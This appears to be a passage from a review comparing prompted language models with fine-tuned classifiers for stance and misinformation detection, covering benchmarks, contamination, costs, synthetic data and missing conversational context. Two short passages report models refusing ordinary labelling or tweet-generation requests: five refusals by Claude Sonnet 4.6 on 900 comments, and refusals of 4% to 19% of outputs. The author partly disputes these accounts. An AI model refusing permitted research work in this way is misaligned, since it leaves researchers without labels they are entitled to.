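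Researchers can better check whether Flan-T5-XXL saw the test tweets in training, because its training data is public. The model was trained on web pages gathered in April 2019 and then on a set of written exercises. The P-Stance tweets date from the 2020 election, so they can't be in the web pages. For SemEval-2016, researchers searched the pages for every test tweet, as written and in lower case, and found none. They also found no matches for "#SemST", a hashtag that appears in every tweet in the dataset. The pages included an announcement of the competition, but not its data.

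Flan-T5's training exercises included stance classification, for example of arguments from a debate website and of Spanish and Catalan tweets about Catalan independence. None used English tweets, so Flan-T5 had not been trained on the test data. But because it had been trained to classify stance, it is zero-shot only in a loose sense.

Because contamination is unlikely, Flan-T5's SemEval results support the case for prompting quite well. On the five main targets, for which the trained systems had labelled tweets, Flan-T5 scored 75.6, below the best trained system's 78.4. On a separate set of tweets about Trump, for which the competition supplied no labelled training tweets, Flan-T5 scored 67.9, above the best earlier system's 63.5.

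### Current models against a fine-tuned one

Flan-T5 and the first ChatGPT are now outdated. The most direct comparison for current models is *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, from October 2026. It tests four general-purpose language models and the decision model Jev on two public datasets and compares them with two fine-tuned classifiers.

VAST consists of English comments from online debates, not tweets. Its test set has 3,006 texts and 759 targets, some of which also occur in the training data. ZS-CSD consists of Chinese online conversations, and the model must judge the last message using the earlier ones as context. It has 2,584 test items and only 45 targets, none of which occur in the training data. Some of these targets are noun phrases and others are full claims.

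The four prompted models received the target, the text and short definitions of the three labels, but no examples. All four ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 received their texts in batches. The fine-tuned classifiers were two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, trained for five rounds on each dataset's own training set. The scores below are macro-F1 over the three labels, out of 100. The last column shows the cost per million classifications, scaled up from the recorded cost of the 3,006 in the VAST test.

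| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD | Cost per million VAST texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | $1,298 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | $1,565 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | $71 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | $34 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | $25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 56.1 | not reported |

On VAST, the larger fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.6 by 1.8 points. Each fine-tuned model was trained only once, and a different random starting point could easily change the score slightly. The larger fine-tuned model's answers to individual texts are also unavailable, so the paper could not test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

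On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 beat the same fine-tuned model by almost 13 points and Sonnet 5 beat it by more than 11. The best model in the paper that introduced the dataset had scored 43.8. A new rumour resembles ZS-CSD more than VAST in that the classifier has never trained on the target. All five prompted models did worse on claims than on noun phrases, but GPT-5.6 scored 70.7 on claims.

It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from the new targets, because ZS-CSD also differs from VAST in its language and its use of conversations. The fine-tuned models were also small and two years old. Fine-tuning a larger model from 2026 might close much of the gap, but this comparison didn't test that.

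The lead is also limited to two models. Two other current models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, did worse on ZS-CSD than the fine-tuned 7B model. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) found a similar split on a related task, detecting anxiety in social media posts. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.2, above GPT-5.6 Luna at 80.6 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 84.6. Small open models have been weaker still. In *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025), Mistral scored 67.1 and Llama 3.1 scored 63.0 on the new targets in VAST, and both improved with fine-tuning. Poor labels from a cheap or old model may therefore reflect the limits of that model rather than a problem with prompting itself.

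### What a million labels cost

Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 price for ChatGPT, a third of a cent per label, comes to about $3,000 per million labels, compared with roughly $90,000 for crowd workers. GPT-5.6 costs $1,298 per million, less than half of that ChatGPT price.

Large studies have often used a trained classifier because prompting a language model for every post was too expensive. *Angry but Accurate* (2026), for example, labelled 1,537,400 pairs of tweets and false Covid-19 claims with a trained entailment classifier. It used GPT-4o only to write extra training data, in the form of realistic tweets that supported, contradicted or ignored a given claim. The classifier worked well, with a macro-F1 of 80.5. But at the VAST price, GPT-5.6 could label all the pairs directly for about $2,000, and Jev for about $38. Most funded projects would spend more than $2,000 on the staff time needed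 to build and test a classifier.

Labelling can cost much more. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that labelling several million items with the most capable models costs five to six figures, whereas five million at the VAST price would cost about $6,500. Batching also lowers the GPT-5.6 figure. Reasoning raises the cost because users pay for reasoning tokens, and longer texts raise it too. On the longer ZS-CSD conversations, the price rises to $1,518 per million for GPT-5.6 and $2,151 for Sonnet 5.

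Ibrahim and Zaki also tested a cheaper arrangement, in which a decision model labels every item and passes its low-confidence items to a language model. This performed as well as the language model alone. If Jev labelled a million posts and passed on 30% of them, the total at VAST prices would be about $414. The saving depends on how well Jev's confidence predicts its errors, and on some tasks it predicts them poorly.

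### Results on newly labelled posts

VAST came out in 2020 and ZS-CSD in 2025, so GPT-5.6 could have been trained on either one. But contamination does not obviously explain its results, because its large lead over the fine-tuned models is on ZS-CSD, which has had five fewer years to spread across the web. This evidence is only indirect, and researchers cannot search GPT-5.6's training data as they did Flan-T5's.

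Testing models on newly labelled posts is more convincing, because a model can't have memorised labels that didn't exist when it was trained, even if it has read the posts. Gilardi and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2023 by adding tweets from January of that year. ChatGPT's accuracy at judging whether a tweet was about content moderation was 59% on these tweets, compared with 70% on tweets from 2020 and 2021. Memorisation of the older tweets could explain the drop, but Gilardi and colleagues attribute it to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which their prompt did not explain how to handle.

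Several studies from 2026 use newer models on new collections of posts. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human labels on sentiment and on stance towards the two countries, with kappas between 0.66 and 0.78. Every open system tested did worse, including entailment classifiers and small language models with several kinds of prompt. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) applied a prompted model to 798 Reddit posts about data centre construction, the kind of recent, local dispute for which prompting seems best suited. With labelling rules written for the subject, the model was nearly as consistent as human reviewers.

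*Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared a model with four graduate students who labelled 40 statements from a deliberation. For each student, the researchers checked whether the model or the student was closer to the consensus of the other three. The model tied with or beat the student in 150 of 160 comparisons. However, the students all agreed on only 37.5% of the statements, so matching one of them was not very hard.

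These targets are countries, a type of building and the subject of a deliberation. For posts paired with a claim, the evidence from new labels is less favourable. Ameen and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on about 750 Truth Social comments from their dataset, whose labels they released after the models' training data had been collected. They compared the models with a support vector machine, a simple classifier, trained on about 600 of the comments at a time and tested on the rest.

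| Model | Macro-F1 without examples |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 |
| o3 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2 |
| Support vector machine, trained | 67.4 |

Only Gemini beat the simple classifier, and only by three points. It reached 78.3 with a few labelled examples in its prompt, but that is no longer zero-shot. Other results favour training more clearly. Fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on Lee and colleagues' Reddit comments about false claims and in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), where models had to identify both the target and the stance in Chinese posts.

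A supporter of prompting could answer that the support vector machine needed 600 labelled comments from the same platform, which a team facing a new rumour doesn't have. They could add that the prompted models were older than the two that did well on ZS-CSD. The first reply seems strong to me because it would hold whatever the scores were. The second implies that the newer models would do better, which remains a prediction until someone runs them on the same comments.

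### A good average can hide a weak label

GPT-5.6's macro-F1 of 73.6 on ZS-CSD is the average of its F1 scores for *favour* (82.7), *against* (79.5) and *neutral* (58.7). The model mislabelled 655 of the 2,584 messages. It confused support with opposition in only 35 of those, and the other 620 errors all involved *neutral*.

Whether this matters depends on the use. A fact-checker looking for rebuttals will rarely get an endorsement by mistake, but a researcher who wants to know what share of messages take any side could get a badly wrong answer. Jev's errors are more damaging because it confused support with opposition in 373 messages, more than ten times as many as GPT-5.6. The two models' averages on VAST were almost identical, so a team that chose between them on that score and the price would not have seen this difference.

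Trained classifiers also perform worse on some labels than others. The classifier in *Angry but Accurate* scored 88.5 on neutral tweets but 74.5 on tweets that contradicted a claim. A prompted model is quicker to fix, because the team can read its errors and rewrite the definition that caused them. For example, the *neutral* option in the ZS-CSD prompt combined several kinds of message, which left a lot to clarify.

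To find a weak label, however, the team needs some human labels of its own. A few hundred would also deal with contamination, since they haven't been published. That is far fewer than a new training set usually requires, but it may be too few to evaluate a rare label. If about 7% of posts were refutations, as in Choi and Ferrara's test set, a random sample of 300 would contain about 22. If the model correctly identified 18 of them, its true recall could plausibly be between 61% and 93%.

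## The case for training a small classifier instead

A team that labels a few hundred posts to check a prompted model could use the same posts to train a classifier. Supporters of training think this is the better use, because examples can show what the labels mean in a particular dispute more precisely than a written definition.

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, gives a Mostly False rating to the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure Covid-19, because he had only wondered aloud whether disinfectant might work inside the body. An invented comment on the claim might read, "One bleach on the rocks for the president, please." The joke relies on the idea that Trump recommended bleach, so annotators may reasonably decide that it supports the claim. A prompt that defines *supports* as agreeing with the statement doesn't settle how to label the joke,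 but a classifier trained on thirty such jokes, all labelled *supports*, will probably give it the same label as the annotators.

The classifier is also cheap to run and never changes. *Whose Side Are You On?* lists rate limits, cost and opaqueness as drawbacks of using large models for labelling. A downloaded classifier has no rate limit, and its owner can still run it when an old rumour returns. For example, the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California began with a video in 2022 and spread again during the wildfires of early 2025.

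Labels are the main expense in training a classifier. For *SCRum-9*, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) spent about $8,150 on human labels for 7,516 replies to rumours, or just over a dollar per reply, with two or three annotators for each. At that rate, 900 labelled posts cost about $980. The same money would buy about 750,000 labels from GPT-5.6 at the VAST price, or nearly 29 million from Qwen3.8-Flash. Training therefore saves money only on large collections, and only if the team doesn't need new labels for the next rumour.

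### Nine models on 900 Reddit comments

Lee and colleagues (June 2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence for training. They chose the two claims above and a third, all of which PolitiFact had checked. The third is that tattoos on the knuckles of Kilmar Ábrego García, a Salvadoran man whom the US deported, prove he belongs to the gang MS-13. The letters "MS13" in the photograph of his knuckles were added digitally.

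The dataset has 300 comments for each claim, selected from 65,173 Reddit comments and divided equally between *belief* (supports), *fact-check* (refutes) and *other* (neither). GPT-4o suggested candidates for each category, and a person accepted or rejected them. Two annotators agreed on 83.4% of the comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Most of their disagreements involved *other*, and they rarely confused *belief* with *fact-check* except when a comment was sarcastic.

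Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two of the nine models, RoBERTa and the even smaller DistilBERT, and gave the other seven no training for the task. Fine-tuning adds a final layer that turns the model's representation of a comment into a score for each label, then adjusts the model's weights to make the human labels more probable. They made up to ten passes over the training comments, stopping early if performance on a held-back 15% no longer improved. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated the test part, so each round had 240 labelled comments per claim to learn from.

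The zero-shot models chose between three general labels: "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The table shows F1 for each label and the macro-F1.

| Model | Supports (*belief*) | Refutes (*fact-check*) | Neither (*other*) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
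| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| BART-MNLI (entailment classifier) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

RoBERTa led Haiku, the best zero-shot model, by 0.12. The difference is statistically significant overall, but not on the tattoo claim alone. The lead was widest on *belief*. Sonnet did worse than Haiku despite being the larger model. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned classifiers are still the more reliable way to find comments that spread misinformation.

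### A prompt without the claim

The prompt in this test contained only an instruction to choose one label, the list of labels and the comment, and did not state the claim. The appendices describe the background to each claim but include no prompt that states the claim.

This matters most for *belief*. The annotation guide counts public outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls to action as belief for the water claim, and anger, ridicule and political humour as belief for the bleach claim. Suppose a comment reads "Take everything they own" (also invented). Someone who knows it is about a couple said to own California's water can see why an annotator might call it belief. Someone who sees only the comment and the option "spreads misinformation" can't tell what misinformation it might spread, and could reasonably choose "neutral or unrelated" instead.

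The annotators also read each comment without its thread, but they had label descriptions written for the claim. RoBERTa never received the claim as text either, but its training comments showed how the annotators had labelled similar outrage. These examples conveyed what the labels meant, and to that extent the result supports training. One sentence stating the claim might have conveyed much of the same information, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

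A second test comes closer to answering this. Lee and colleagues replaced the three general labels with six for each claim and then converted the answers back to the original three categories. The labels for the water claim were *outrage*, *endorse*, *fact-check*, *scepticism*, *meta* and *off-topic*, while those for the tattoo claim included *criminal* and *photoshop*. The macro-F1 scores for each claim were:

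| Model | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, general labels | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, topic-specific labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Sonnet's average rose from 0.42 to 0.57. Its F1 for *belief*, previously 0.17, became 0.72 for water, 0.46 for bleach and 0.47 for tattoos. These average 0.55, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52. Weakness on *belief* is the main reason Lee and colleagues give for training a classifier, and for Sonnet it disappeared once the labels hinted at the dispute. RoBERTa's remaining lead came mostly from *other*. The new labels did not help every model. Haiku's score on the bleach claim fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and Llama-3-70B's F1 for *belief* on the water claim was only 0.09.

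The second test also has flaws, which could bias the scores in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues chose the topic-specific labels by looking through the annotated comments, which were also the test comments. This probably raised the prompted models' scores, and a team copying the method would first have to label and read a few hundred comments, work that zero-shot classification is supposed to avoid. The scoring, however, may have penalised good answers. As the paper describes the conversion, *scepticism* and *photoshop* both count as *other*, but the annotation guide treats scepticism about the claim and spotting the altered photograph as signs of *fact-check*. A model that answered *photoshop* for a comment exposing the overlay would therefore be marked wrong.

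Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low score on *belief* to safety training, which they think makes the model reluctant to assert that a comment "spreads misinformation". They cite its refusals as a sign of this. But Sonnet refused only five of the 900 comments, and an older Sonnet model labelled those five instead, so the refusals can't explain a score of 0.17. A more general reluctance is possible, and would help to explain why Haiku did better with the same prompt. The missing claim could explain much of the problem equally well, because without it there was often no evidence that a comment spread anything false. Better results with topic-specific labels fit both explanations.

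Putting the claim in the prompt would help to separate them. Lee and colleagues spent $2.80 on 1,930 calls to Sonnet 4.6, so rerunning all 900 comments this way would cost less than two dollars. Until someone does, their results show that a small model trained on a few hundred labelled comments can beat Sonnet 4.6 when the prompt gives general labels and omits the claim. They don't show that the small model would beat Sonnet 4.6 when the prompt states the claim, or that it would beat newer models.

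### When the prompt includes the claim

In the *FACT-GPT* experiment, Choi and Ferrara included the claim in the prompt, and crowd workers labelled the 1,225 test pairs. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is fairer than Lee and colleagues' because the models on both sides received the tweet and the claim.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, supports | F1, refutes | F1, neither |
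|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 63% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 58% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 73% | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7b, zero-shot | 40% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b, fine-tuned | 73% | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 46% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7b from 40% to 73%, ten points above GPT-4. Most of that lead came from tweets that support a claim. GPT-4 was still best at recognising tweets that refute a claim, but the test had only about 90 of them, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.46 could easily be chance.

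The results are less encouraging for a very small classifier. Llama-2-7b has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is small only compared with GPT-4. BERT-base, which is close in size to the models that did well in Lee and colleagues' test, reached 46%, below the 53% that always answering *entailment* would score. It may have needed real examples, since none of the fine-tuned models in *FACT-GPT* were trained on human-labelled tweets.

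### Training on posts that a model has written

Choi and Ferrara avoided the cost of human labels by having three language models write the training tweets. They prompted each model to write a tweet that would make a given claim true, make it false or leave it open, and used the requested relationship as the label. Each model wrote 3,675 tweets, one per label for each of the 1,225 claims.

*Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models* (Choi and Ferrara, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes example tweets for the Bluetooth rumour. In the supporting tweet, a vaccinated writer says "now apparently I'm a walking Bluetooth signal!" In the refuting tweet, the writer talked with a vaccinated friend and neither phone picked up a signal. The first tweet reads as a joke, like the one about the vaccinated father, and training on its label teaches a classifier to count such jokes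 as support.

The quality of the generated tweets made a large difference. GPT-3.5 reached 73% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's tweets, 60% on Llama-2-70b's and 57% on its own, which was slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. The generated tweets covered the same claims as the test, though the training data included none of the real tweets. This advantage is partly fair, because a team can generate posts about a new claim on the day it appears. But the test didn't measure how well the classifiers would do on claims missing from their training data.

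In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much synthetic posts help when a team already has real ones. They used DeBERTa, a small model already trained to recognise entailment, and gave it both the claim and the tweet. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 human-labelled pairs raised its macro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.77 and its F1 for opposing tweets from 0.27 to 0.72. This is strong evidence that real examples help a small classifier, but it doesn't show how well a few hundred would work, and the study didn't run a prompted large model on the same test.

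Choi and colleagues then made the training set five times as large by adding synthetic tweets. Tweets from GPT-4o raised the score only to 0.79, and translating the real tweets into another language and back did just as well. Tweets from GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.69. One problem was that refusals made up between 4% and 19% of the output, depending on the model, and had to be removed. Another was that the models sometimes produced tweets taking the wrong side. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet claiming that boiled garlic cures Covid-19, one of the four was a warning that it doesn't. That tweet would be wrongly labelled as support in the training set.

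### When a trained classifier meets a new rumour

Lee and colleagues trained and tested their RoBERTa classifier on the same three claims. *Using Gaussian Processes for Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media* (2016) argued that testing on unseen rumours is a more realistic way to evaluate a rumour-tracking system. Trained classifiers look weaker in that setting. A comparison by Garg and Caragea, described in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), fits this pattern. With full training data, BERT-type classifiers were generally competitive with Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 beat them on one zero-shot benchmark.

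Li (2026), in *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification*, measured the loss on rumours directly. The classifiers were trained on RumourEval 2019, whose training rumours came mostly from breaking news such as shootings. They then labelled 1,151 replies to 16 tweets that spread rumours in Ireland about subjects such as Brexit, Irish politics and Covid-19. The prompted models were given the same tweets and replies.

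The main score was weighted F2, a variant of F1 that counts recall more heavily than precision. *Support* and *deny* together make up 80% of the score, and *comment* only 5%.

| Model | RumourEval, weighted F2 | Irish rumours, weighted F2 | Irish rumours, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, trained | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of two BERTweet models, trained | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
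| Mixtral, zero-shot | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

BERTweet, a small model built from tweets, was the best classifier on RumourEval but lost two fifths of its score on the Irish rumours. Its recall for supporting replies fell by 83%. Two thirds of its training replies were comments, and on the Irish rumours the trained classifiers tended to mistake support and denial for comment. The RumourEval test also used rumours that were absent from the training data, so unfamiliar rumours can't be the only reason for the fall. The Irish rumours also differed in subject and vocabulary, and only 35% of the replies to them were comments, compared with 81% in the RumourEval test.

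Llama-3-8B appears to have overtaken the trained classifiers on weighted F2, but largely because it answered *deny* too often. It recognised 90% of the denials, but also labelled 67% of the supporting replies and 68% of the comments as denials. Altogether it labelled about three quarters of the replies as denials, when the true share was just over a third, so a team relying on it would wrongly conclude that most people rejected the rumours. On macro-F1, the best trained classifier was still slightly ahead of every prompted model. Li's results therefore show that trained classifiers lost most of their lead on unfamiliar rumours, but not that a small prompted model from 2024 was a good replacement.

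Labels from older datasets can still be useful if a team combines them well. Hou and colleagues had few labelled tweets about Covid-19 misinformation. Their classifier did best when they trained it first on general entailment data and then on older rumour datasets, after removing some posts from the overrepresented labels.

Li got a larger improvement from synthetic replies. Llama-2-13b wrote 480 replies to 12 tweets spreading rumours in Ireland, with ten replies per tweet for each of the four stances. A BERTweet model trained only on RumourEval scored 0.25 on the Irish test, and further training on the synthetic replies raised this to 0.56. Its macro-F1 also rose, from 0.37 to 0.52. RumourEval's human labels were still necessary, because a model trained on the synthetic replies alone scored only 0.24.

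Li also used Llama-2-13b to label 3,000 real replies for BERTweet to train on. BERTweet then scored 0.49, lower than when it trained on the 480 replies Llama had written. Writing a reply that denies a rumour may be easier for a model than recognising such a reply. The same thing may have happened in *FACT-GPT*, where models trained on GPT-4's tweets became more accurate than GPT-4. But in a sample of Li's synthetic replies, human annotators agreed with the intended stance only 64% of the time, and generating more than 20 replies per stance for each tweet made the classifier worse.

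Li and colleagues used a related method for *SCRum-9*, a set of replies to rumour tweets in nine languages. After training on synthetic and unlabelled posts, XLM-R, a small multilingual model, beat the large language models they tested on both *SCRum-9* and RumourEval 2019. Their test is closer than Lee and colleagues' to classifying posts about a new rumour, and the models judged each reply against the rumour tweet, but the large models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 beat a fine-tuned model on new targets, but that model had no synthetic posts about those targets to train on. Adding some might narrow the gap, though a large language model would have to write them.

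## The case that some posts cannot be judged from their text alone

Someone might reply "Exactly. Thank you for saying this" to a post about a rumour involving vaccines and Bluetooth. The reply supports the rumour if the post spreads it and refutes the rumour if the post debunks it. A classifier that receives only the reply can't determine its stance, regardless of the model's size or the amount of labelled training data. In comparisons of prompting and training, such errors count against the model, but on another view many of them come from missing information that neither method can supply.

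Burnham argues that some posts cannot be judged from their text alone, using two SemEval-2016 tweets about Univision, a Spanish-language television network in the US. Annotators labelled each tweet's stance on Donald Trump. In the first, the author tags Trump's account and supposes that Univision must be fair and balanced, which annotators labelled *against*. In the second, the author plans to watch much more Univision to support the network, which annotators labelled *neutral*. Burnham's explanation is that only the first tweet's annotators knew that Trump had quarrelled with Univision.

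The tweets may be harder to judge than Burnham suggests. The first could be sarcastic, in which case its author is attacking Univision and probably sides with Trump. The second, as Burnham prints it, breaks off just before naming the network's opponent. Mohammad and colleagues removed the search hashtag from each tweet before annotators saw it, so the missing word may have been a search hashtag.

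Burnham's coders disagreed more often about texts that didn't name Trump. They also disagreed more often when a topic classifier was used instead of a keyword to separate the texts, on 32.6% of those classified as not about Trump and 18.1% of those classified as about him.

Trump's quarrel with Univision was public, so a large language model's training data may cover it, and a prompt can mention it. But a model can't learn from training which post a reply was answering.

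### Scoring how hard a post is

*SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) tries to measure how much a classifier has to infer. Its index combines seven scores, each from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The last column shows invented scores for the second Univision tweet, with Trump as the target.

| Property | What makes it hard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | The text doesn't mention the target | 4 |
| Scope | The text is mainly about something else | 3 |
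| Background knowledge | The reader has to know about an event, a law or a group | 3 |
| Gap between sentiment and stance | The emotion points the other way from the stance | 3 |
| Indirectness | The author uses sarcasm, metaphor or implication | 2 |
| Ambiguity of the label | More than one label is defensible | 1 |
| Conversational context | The text depends on earlier messages | 0 |

The index is 0.65 × (mean ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (maximum ÷ 4), so it runs from 0 to 1. The seven example scores add up to 16, so their mean is 2.29. The first term is 0.65 × 0.57 = 0.37, the second is 0.35 × 1 = 0.35, and the index is 0.72. The second term ensures that one severe obstacle still raises the index substantially when the other scores are low. A text with a single 4 and six zeros would score 0.44.

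GPT-4o-mini scored the texts on the seven properties, with instructions not to predict their stance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also scored 200 of the texts, and the three models' scores largely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77).

Niu and Zhang applied the index to 1,249 SemEval tweets and 1,460 comments from VAST. Among texts that express a stance according to their gold labels, accuracy was 75.5% for an index below 0.45, 60.5% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% at 0.70 or above, which is about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. But the index is much better at ranking groups of texts than at predicting single answers. Its correlation with whether an individual answer was right was only −0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation.

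The kind of error also changed with difficulty. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini labelled SemEval tweets, where *none* is the equivalent of *neither*.

| Index | Answered *against* | Answered *none* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61% | 1% | 86% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 61% | 2% | 72% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70% | 17% | 57% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 67% | 29% | 52% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43% | 55% | 38% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23% | 75% | 38% |

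On the easier tweets, the model's typical mistake was to label a tweet *against* when it expressed no opposition, and its use of *against* peaked at 81% for an index between 0.3 and 0.4. On the hardest tweets it mostly answered *none*. A researcher counting stances would therefore overcount opposition in plain posts and undercount opinions of any kind in indirect ones.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, had the same pattern with different boundaries. Its accuracy between 0.4 and 0.5 was 70%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini, and it answered *against* less often. But between 0.7 and 0.8 it answered *none* 84% of the time.

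### Missing information or a failure to use it

*None* is the right label when a text doesn't contain enough evidence. In VAST, 250 of the 288 hardest comments had that gold label, so a model that answered *none* was usually correct. In SemEval, however, annotators had labelled 87 of the hard tweets *against*, and the model labelled 68 of those *none*.

Those 68 tweets fit poorly with the view that information was missing. Annotators judged them from the text, without even the search hashtag, and a tweet received a label only if at least 60% of its annotators agreed. Either the tweets contained enough information for a well-informed reader and the model failed to use it, or the annotators read too much into them. The second explanation is plausible. In another of Burnham's examples, a SemEval tweet mocks an unnamed man for ignoring that the US was "invaded, & plundered, not discovered". Annotators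 labelled it *against* Trump, although nothing in it identifies him.

Niu and Zhang also tested whether better prompting could improve accuracy on the hardest SemEval tweets. Besides the plain prompt, they tried 14 methods of the kind described in a later section, and dropped one because its answers were badly formatted. None of the other 13 beat the plain prompt's accuracy of 58.3%. A majority vote over repeated answers matched it, adding Wikipedia text gave 57.8%, and a debate between several instances of the model gave 47.1%. The 58.3% is higher than the 32.3% above because it includes tweets with the gold label *none*. These made up about half of the 187 tweets in the trial, so answering *none* every time would have scored about 50%, more than the debate did.

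Niu and Zhang conclude that judging many of these tweets requires information about the conversation or the author, which Wikipedia can't provide. That is plausible, but their trial shows only that several popular remedies fail. They didn't test whether supplying the missing context would help.

The results are also limited because the models date from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all the targets were people or topics, not full statements. No human rated the difficulty of the texts. GPT-4o-mini did, and it also produced many of the labels, so a tweet that confused it could get both a high difficulty index and a wrong label. The counts for the hardest SemEval group are also hard to reconcile. It has 187 tweets in the trial but 299 in the results by difficulty, where GPT-4o-mini was right only 38% of the time.

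### Sarcasm and indirect comments

Newer models have the same trouble with jokes when they can't see the conversation. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns indirect and playful comments from four Chinese platforms into 4,735 multiple-choice questions about what each comment meant. One comment reads "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across". It alters a saying that the Buddha ferries those who have an affinity with him, and it seems odd until the reader learns that it appeared under an advertisement for emigrating on a religious visa.

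Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average when they had the preceding conversation, and 29.6% when they had only the comment. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. This is the clearest measurement of how much missing context lowers recent models' accuracy, but it overstates the effect for ordinary posts because Hong and colleagues kept comments that people couldn't understand in isolation and discarded questions that were answerable without context.

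A classifier may not need the whole conversation. When Hong and colleagues removed only the comment's direct parent, three models lost just over one percentage point each. Removing the original post lowered the models' scores by six or seven points. The remaining messages evidently made up for much of the missing context.

Even with context, the models didn't reach human accuracy. People answered 90.8% of a random sample of 300 questions correctly, 22 points above the models' average on the full set. One common error was to read a nasty comment as a kind one. DeepSeek, for example, read a sneer at a lawyer with Down's syndrome as praise for the lawyer's achievement. A stance classifier that made this error would record the author's contempt as support.

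Some of the 22-point gap may come from the questions, which the models wrote and people then checked. GPT-5.5 got 97% of its own questions right but only 63% of those by other models, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B led with 81%. The task also tests more than stance, since a model can misunderstand a pun and still recognise which side the pun's author is on.

### Replies, shared posts and images

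Several stance datasets include the earlier messages in a conversation because their creators consider them necessary for judging stance. Ameen and colleagues write that stance in deeply nested threads can't be reliably inferred without the replies in between. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the Chinese dataset ZS-CSD, describes a user whose stance is clear from earlier messages but not from their last sentence. A classifier trained on the dataset misclassified this user's stance because it relied on the emotion in that sentence.

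Current models can follow such conversations fairly well. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, which used ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 scored a macro-F1 of 79.7 on conversations of two messages and 68.2 on those of six or more. Claude Sonnet 5 fell less, from 74.8 to 70.1. Both scored lower on messages with no conversation before them (64.3 and 59.8), but there were only 45 of those. The paper didn't test either model on the same messages with and without their history, so these scores don't show how much the history helped.

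The earlier messages aren't always available, and no prompt can recover one that has been deleted. Joseph and colleagues told annotators to open a tweet on the platform if it seemed to lack context, but some replies no longer linked to anything because someone had deleted a message in the chain.

Shared posts are a different problem, because a reader can't know whether someone who passes on the headline "Doctor says vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals" without comment believes it. The SemEval instructions and the prompt template shown earlier both have a rule for such cases, so the label doesn't depend on what the person believes. In the template, *supports* includes passing the statement on as true.

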